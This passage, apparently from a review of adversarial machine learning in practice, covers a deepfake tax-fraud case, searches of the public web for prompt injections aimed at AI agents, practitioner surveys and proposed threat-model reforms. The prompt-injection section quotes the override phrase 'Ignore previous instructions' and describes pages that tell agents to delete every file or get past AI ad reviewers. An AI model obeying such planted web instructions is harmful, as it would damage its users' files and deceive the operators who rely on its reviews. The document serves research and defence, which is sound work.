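According to Eykholt and colleagues, two people began committing tax fraud in 2018 by exploiting a face recognition system used for Chinese tax services. They obtained high-quality photographs of other people and used a deepfake app to animate them into lifelike videos. They then used a modified phone that bypassed its own camera and sent the videos directly to the verification software.

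The software had to check that the face belonged to the right person and that a live person was in front of the camera. The animated images passed both checks, and the fraudsters used the false identities to set up a shell company. In their reviews, Eykholt and colleagues say that the company then issued fake tax invoices, while Raff and colleagues say that the attackers sent invoices to the government and obtained $77 million.

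Neither account mentions a gradient of the target or a search for the image with the highest loss. The deepfake app used machine learning, but its developers presumably trained it to make faces look realistic, not to defeat this system. Eykholt and colleagues describe the attack as closer to brute force, because the verification app seems to have allowed unlimited attempts without a penalty. They still count it as a real case of evasion.

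The case does not fit the formal definition well. The photograph did show the person whose identity the fraudsters were using, so the face matcher's output was correct. The error was accepting the image as live. Training the face matcher to withstand small pixel changes would not have helped.

Raff and colleagues suggest requiring people to register in person and giving them a cryptographic key for signing later requests. They think fingerprints or a combination of checks would also have made the fraud harder. A limit on failed attempts would have been easy to add, though nobody has reported how many attempts the fraudsters needed.

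### Prompt injection on public websites

In 2026, Google described a search of the public web for prompt injections aimed at visitors' AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google used a collection of 2 to 3 billion pages a month, mainly from blogs, forums and other static sites, and left out social media. SecurityWeek reports that Google searched for known injection patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives.

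Most of what the reviewers found came from individual site authors who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. Several sites tried to damage the computers of people who used AI assistants, including one with commands to delete every file. Google considered that injection unlikely to succeed and said the site authors had not reproduced more advanced techniques, according to a passage from its report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

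The security company Forcepoint published the results of its own search in the same week. Help Net Security reports that Forcepoint found real attacks by looking for phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions".

Other attackers have had clearer commercial motives. OffSeq's *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild*, a second-hand summary of an investigation, describes pages written to get past AI systems that review advertisements, and others meant to influence search rankings through AI agents. Someone with a banned advertisement can now try writing instructions to the reviewing software instead of altering the image. According to the summary, no such exploits are known to be widespread.

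The attacks in these reports appear to use plain language, but the searches were much better at finding plain language than anything else. Optimised suffixes have no standard wording, and two with the same purpose may share no words. A search for known phrases would find one only if the attacker had put a familiar phrase beside it.

Researchers could look for improbable text instead, as a perplexity filter does. But a filter that wrongly flagged one ordinary page in 1,000 would produce 2 million false alarms in a collection of 2 billion pages. A search of public pages also misses instructions in emails and private documents, and it misses pages that show different text to AI agents than to other visitors.

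Attackers still have good reasons to use plain language. The owner of a web page does not know which agents will read it, and a string optimised for one model may not work on another. A plain-language instruction takes almost no effort to write and can target every agent at once. Attacks that people wrote by hand also succeeded against every model in the public contests.

Attackers may change their methods if companies start to block the familiar phrases. The easiest change would be to reword the instruction, which a language model can do without access to the target's gradient, as *AutoDojo* showed against several defences.

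## Surveys of practitioners and of research papers

Surveys can reach people whose employers have withheld an attack from the incident databases or have never looked for one. Literature reviews show which kinds of attackers researchers study.

### What practitioners report

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports on interviews by Microsoft researchers at 28 organisations, most of them large and in sensitive fields such as security, health care and government. At each one, the researchers spoke to a model developer and someone responsible for security, sometimes the same person. Only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their models. One security analyst named targeted phishing emails and malware as the main threats and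 said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

The researchers also asked which attack would affect each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft and two chose adversarial examples. The published counts add up to 29, although each organisation had one choice. Nobody chose physical attacks such as altered road signs, perhaps because these organisations did not make cars or drones. The question was about damage, so the answers do not show how likely people thought each attack was.

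Two more studies followed in 2021. *"I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems"*, by Boenisch and colleagues, had a sample of 83 or 72 people, depending on which later paper is cited. It found low awareness of security, according to *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022). For *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), which appeared at a conference in 2022, Bieringer and colleagues used interviews and drawings to learn how 15 practitioners at European start-ups pictured adversarial attacks. Most did not understand the subject well enough to secure a system in use.

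Grosse and colleagues collected anonymous questionnaires from 139 practitioners. Of these, 24 (17.3 per cent) had seen someone get around one of their AI systems. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power, and nine gave answers too vague to classify. The other five described attacks on machine learning:

- Job seekers had flooded a recruitment system to improve their chances.
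- Two people reported driverless cars that misread images, but doubted that anyone had caused the errors deliberately.
- Workers who labelled training data feared that automation would replace them, and delayed or sabotaged the labelling.
- Someone had retrained systems to give false outputs, with no further details.

None of these descriptions mentions a computed change to an input, though they are very short.

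In their comments, 54 people explained why evasion was relevant to them and 49 why it was not. Of the 49, eleven thought an attacker could not reach the model's inputs, ten pointed to how they used the model, and seven doubted that anyone would have a motive. These are reasonable grounds under the payoff inequality. However, five people had confused the model's inputs with its training data.

The researchers also asked about a threat they had made up, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Participants rated it as less relevant than the real attacks, so the ratings are somewhat informative, but a few were very worried about it.

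The most recent survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), is much smaller. It covered 12 professionals recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni network. Concern about attacks on machine learning was significantly associated with a background in security (p = 0.017 and 0.035 on two measures) but not with a background in machine learning. Neither security result would remain significant after the usual correction for running six tests. The academic half of the comparison consists of students who tried a hacking exercise on poisoned training data, so it reveals little about what researchers think of evasion.

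### What outsiders can reach

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked practitioners what access outsiders have to their systems. Between April and July 2023, 271 people filled in all or part of the questionnaire. The researchers compared their answers with the access that six well-studied attacks require.

| Attack | What the attacker must reach | Systems that allow it |
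|---|---|---|
| Evasion, white-box | inputs and the model itself | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | inputs | 34.6% |
| Model theft and membership inference | inputs and outputs | 35 to 37% |
| Poisoning | training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Property inference | the model itself | 4.8% |

Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, and property inference reveals general facts about that data. A backdoor is a pattern planted during training that later triggers an output the attacker chose.

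All six attacks are therefore possible somewhere, but few systems give outsiders the access that white-box research assumes. Gradient attacks are not limited to the 4 per cent of systems that do, because an attacker who can send queries and see the answers may be able to train a copy and compute gradients on that, as researchers did with Proofpoint's spam filter. The poisoning figure also leaves out attackers who might alter public data before it is collected for training. Of the people whose training data was closed to outsiders, fewer than half said that none of it came from public sources.

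Grosse and colleagues then compared the number of queries that systems allow with the number that 11 published black-box evasion attacks need.

| Number of queries | Systems with this limit | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| none | 36.5% | – |
| under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| unlimited | 15.6% | – |

They conclude that papers assume impractical numbers of queries, because most of the attacks need a number in a range where few systems set their limit. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works where the limit is higher or absent. About 24 per cent of the systems would allow at least 1,000 queries, and an attack that needed only a few dozen could work on up to 44 per cent. Cutting the number of queries would therefore make attacks more widely usable, but the number that existing attacks need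 does not make them unrealistic.

The systems also often have smaller inputs than the usual test cases. More than half of the participants worked with between 10 and 1,000 features per input, compared with the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. In the linear example given earlier, the advantage of a designed change over a random one falls from a factor of 55 for CIFAR-10 to 10 for an input with 100 features. Results on photographs may therefore exaggerate how much tiny changes can add up in such systems, though an attacker may be able to make larger changes to the inputs.

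These figures may understate attackers' access. The percentages are shares of all 271 participants, including those who skipped a question. The questionnaire also grouped a company's clients with its employees, so a customer who buys a product and takes it apart may not count as an outsider. And participants could report only the routes they knew about.

Participants' knowledge of AI security was not significantly related to how much access their systems gave. Grosse and colleagues suggest that business models or the type of application may matter more. If so, a company that is safe from query attacks today may become exposed when it opens its service to the public.

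### Does low concern mean low risk?

Apruzzese and colleagues take the surveys up to 2022 as evidence that practitioners give attacks on models a low priority. This could be because practitioners know little about them. In the 2022 survey, people who knew more about such attacks rated them more worrying, although people already worried may also be more likely to study them.

Practitioners may also fail to notice attacks. Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers could not detect or respond to an attack on a machine-learning system. Respondents to the 2024 questionnaire rated their chance of noticing an attack, but their answers spread so evenly around the middle of the scale that the researchers discarded them. In the 2022 survey, 3.6 per cent of participants described an attack on machine learning. If people recognise only one such attack in five, about 18 per cent could have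 faced one.

Alternatively, practitioners may be right to deal with easier attacks first. Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a Twitter discussion from July 2022 that began when Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI team at the security company Sophos, wrote that adversarial examples were not its first priority. Konstantin Berlin, the head of the team, asked why they should be, when many attacks that were more common already got past detectors. He argued that the optimisation is easier than building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common, and he bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale.

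Battista Biggio, who co-wrote *Wild Patterns*, replied that the research makes attacks harder and shows that some detector designs are much less secure than others. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two sides had different attackers in mind. Berlin's argument depends on a high volume of attacks, so it applies less well to someone who prepares one careful attack on one target.

A malware contest in 2020 supports Berlin's point about attacks that take less effort. The best defence, which included a layer to catch attackers who query the detector, stopped 77 per cent of the altered malware that contestants submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their samples past every detector, mainly by hiding each malicious program inside another program. A company whose detector fails against that trick has little reason to start by defending against gradient-based attacks.

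Researchers can reply that low demand for defences is a poor guide to future risk, because demand often follows an incident. Kumar and colleagues give an example from ordinary software. In 2001 the Code Red worm exploited a single faulty line in Microsoft's web server. In January 2002 Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security flaws, and much of the industry later adopted the resulting practices. Windows Vista had 45 per cent fewer reported vulnerabilities than Windows XP. Kumar and colleagues also suspect that poisoning topped their list because people remembered Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

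The 2022 survey similarly found that organisations that had experienced an attack or other circumvention had more safeguards, such as documentation and incident response plans. This may be because organisations with more safeguards notice more incidents, rather than because incidents lead them to add safeguards.

This reply explains why companies might be unprepared, but it does not show that gradient attacks are coming. Some warnings have also been wrong or premature. In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30 per cent of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. Grosse and colleagues concluded in 2022 that incidents involving machine learning were less common than ordinary security incidents.

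The law can also create demand. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to address threats including poisoning and evasion "where appropriate". Based on the access figures, this qualification appears to matter, because many systems give outsiders no way to carry out some of these attacks.

### What researchers study

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Two researchers read each paper independently and answered the same 12 questions about it.

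| Characteristic | Share of the 88 papers |
|---|---|
| focuses on attacks, not defences | 72% |
| studies evasion | 52% |
| tests only neural networks | 89% |
| uses images | 63% |
| uses malware, phishing or network intrusions | 5% |
| experiments on benchmarks, not deployed systems | 80% |
| does not mention cost | 27% |
| releases its code | 51% |

More than half of the papers measured some resource or trade-off, such as the number of queries or the accuracy lost by using a defence. The audit highlights three that gave costs in money. One used light projectors, some costing a few hundred dollars, to fool object detectors. The other two calculated that their queries to commercial services would cost a few dollars. These figures cover equipment and queries but not people's time or skill.

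Between 2019 and 2021, the share of papers that used images fell from over three-quarters to about half, while the share that measured a cost rose from under 30 per cent to over 60 per cent. Eykholt and colleagues' count of papers from 2023 suggests that the emphasis on attacks has lasted.

The audit leaves out machine-learning conferences, which published many of the defences that re-tests later broke, so its percentages do not describe the whole field. Apruzzese and colleagues object to the blind spots that arise when most papers test neural networks on photographs, though they stress that no single paper is wrong to do so.

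### Proposed reforms

They first propose that a threat model should state what the attacker knows about every component of a system and what the attacker can do to it. They would drop the terms "white-box" and "black-box" because papers use them inconsistently. One audited paper uses "white-box" for an attacker who knows everything about the model except its training data, while another calls nearly the same attacker "gray-box". They suggest describing the attacker's knowledge of each named component as "perfect", "limited" or "zero", and noting whether the attacker can read the component, change it or both.

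The second proposal is to estimate costs for both attacker and defender. A researcher would compare the attacker's benefit and cost to judge how likely an attack is, combine that with the damage to estimate the risk, and then ask whether a defence costs less than it saves. The attacker's cost should include human effort. One suggestion is to estimate how long the attack code took to write, for example from its version history. This measure is admittedly imperfect. It would overstate the cost to a criminal who downloads the finished code or has an AI agent write it.

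They also want companies to give researchers more access. Companies could pay outsiders who report weaknesses, assign staff to handle researchers' requests, or publish outlines of their systems, as the paper does for Facebook. Finally, they ask researchers to release their code and others to treat mistakes in it as a chance to learn. Critics found flaws in the evaluation of DeepSec, a testing platform, partly because its developers had published the code.

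None of this would rule out the usual worst-case tests. Apruzzese and colleagues say it is appropriate for researchers to study attackers with perfect knowledge and reasonable for companies to put more common threats first.

Grosse and colleagues took up the second proposal in 2024, calling for threat models to include cost as a further dimension, although their own survey measured access. Other work fits the proposals, though it may not have been a response to them. Debenedetti and colleagues assigned a cost to queries that a filter flags, Allagan and colleagues assigned one to each change to a phishing site, and Libon and colleagues specified which features of a commercial service an attacker can use. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped to re-test twelve defences for language models. Some papers from 2026 still use the standard norm-ball test.
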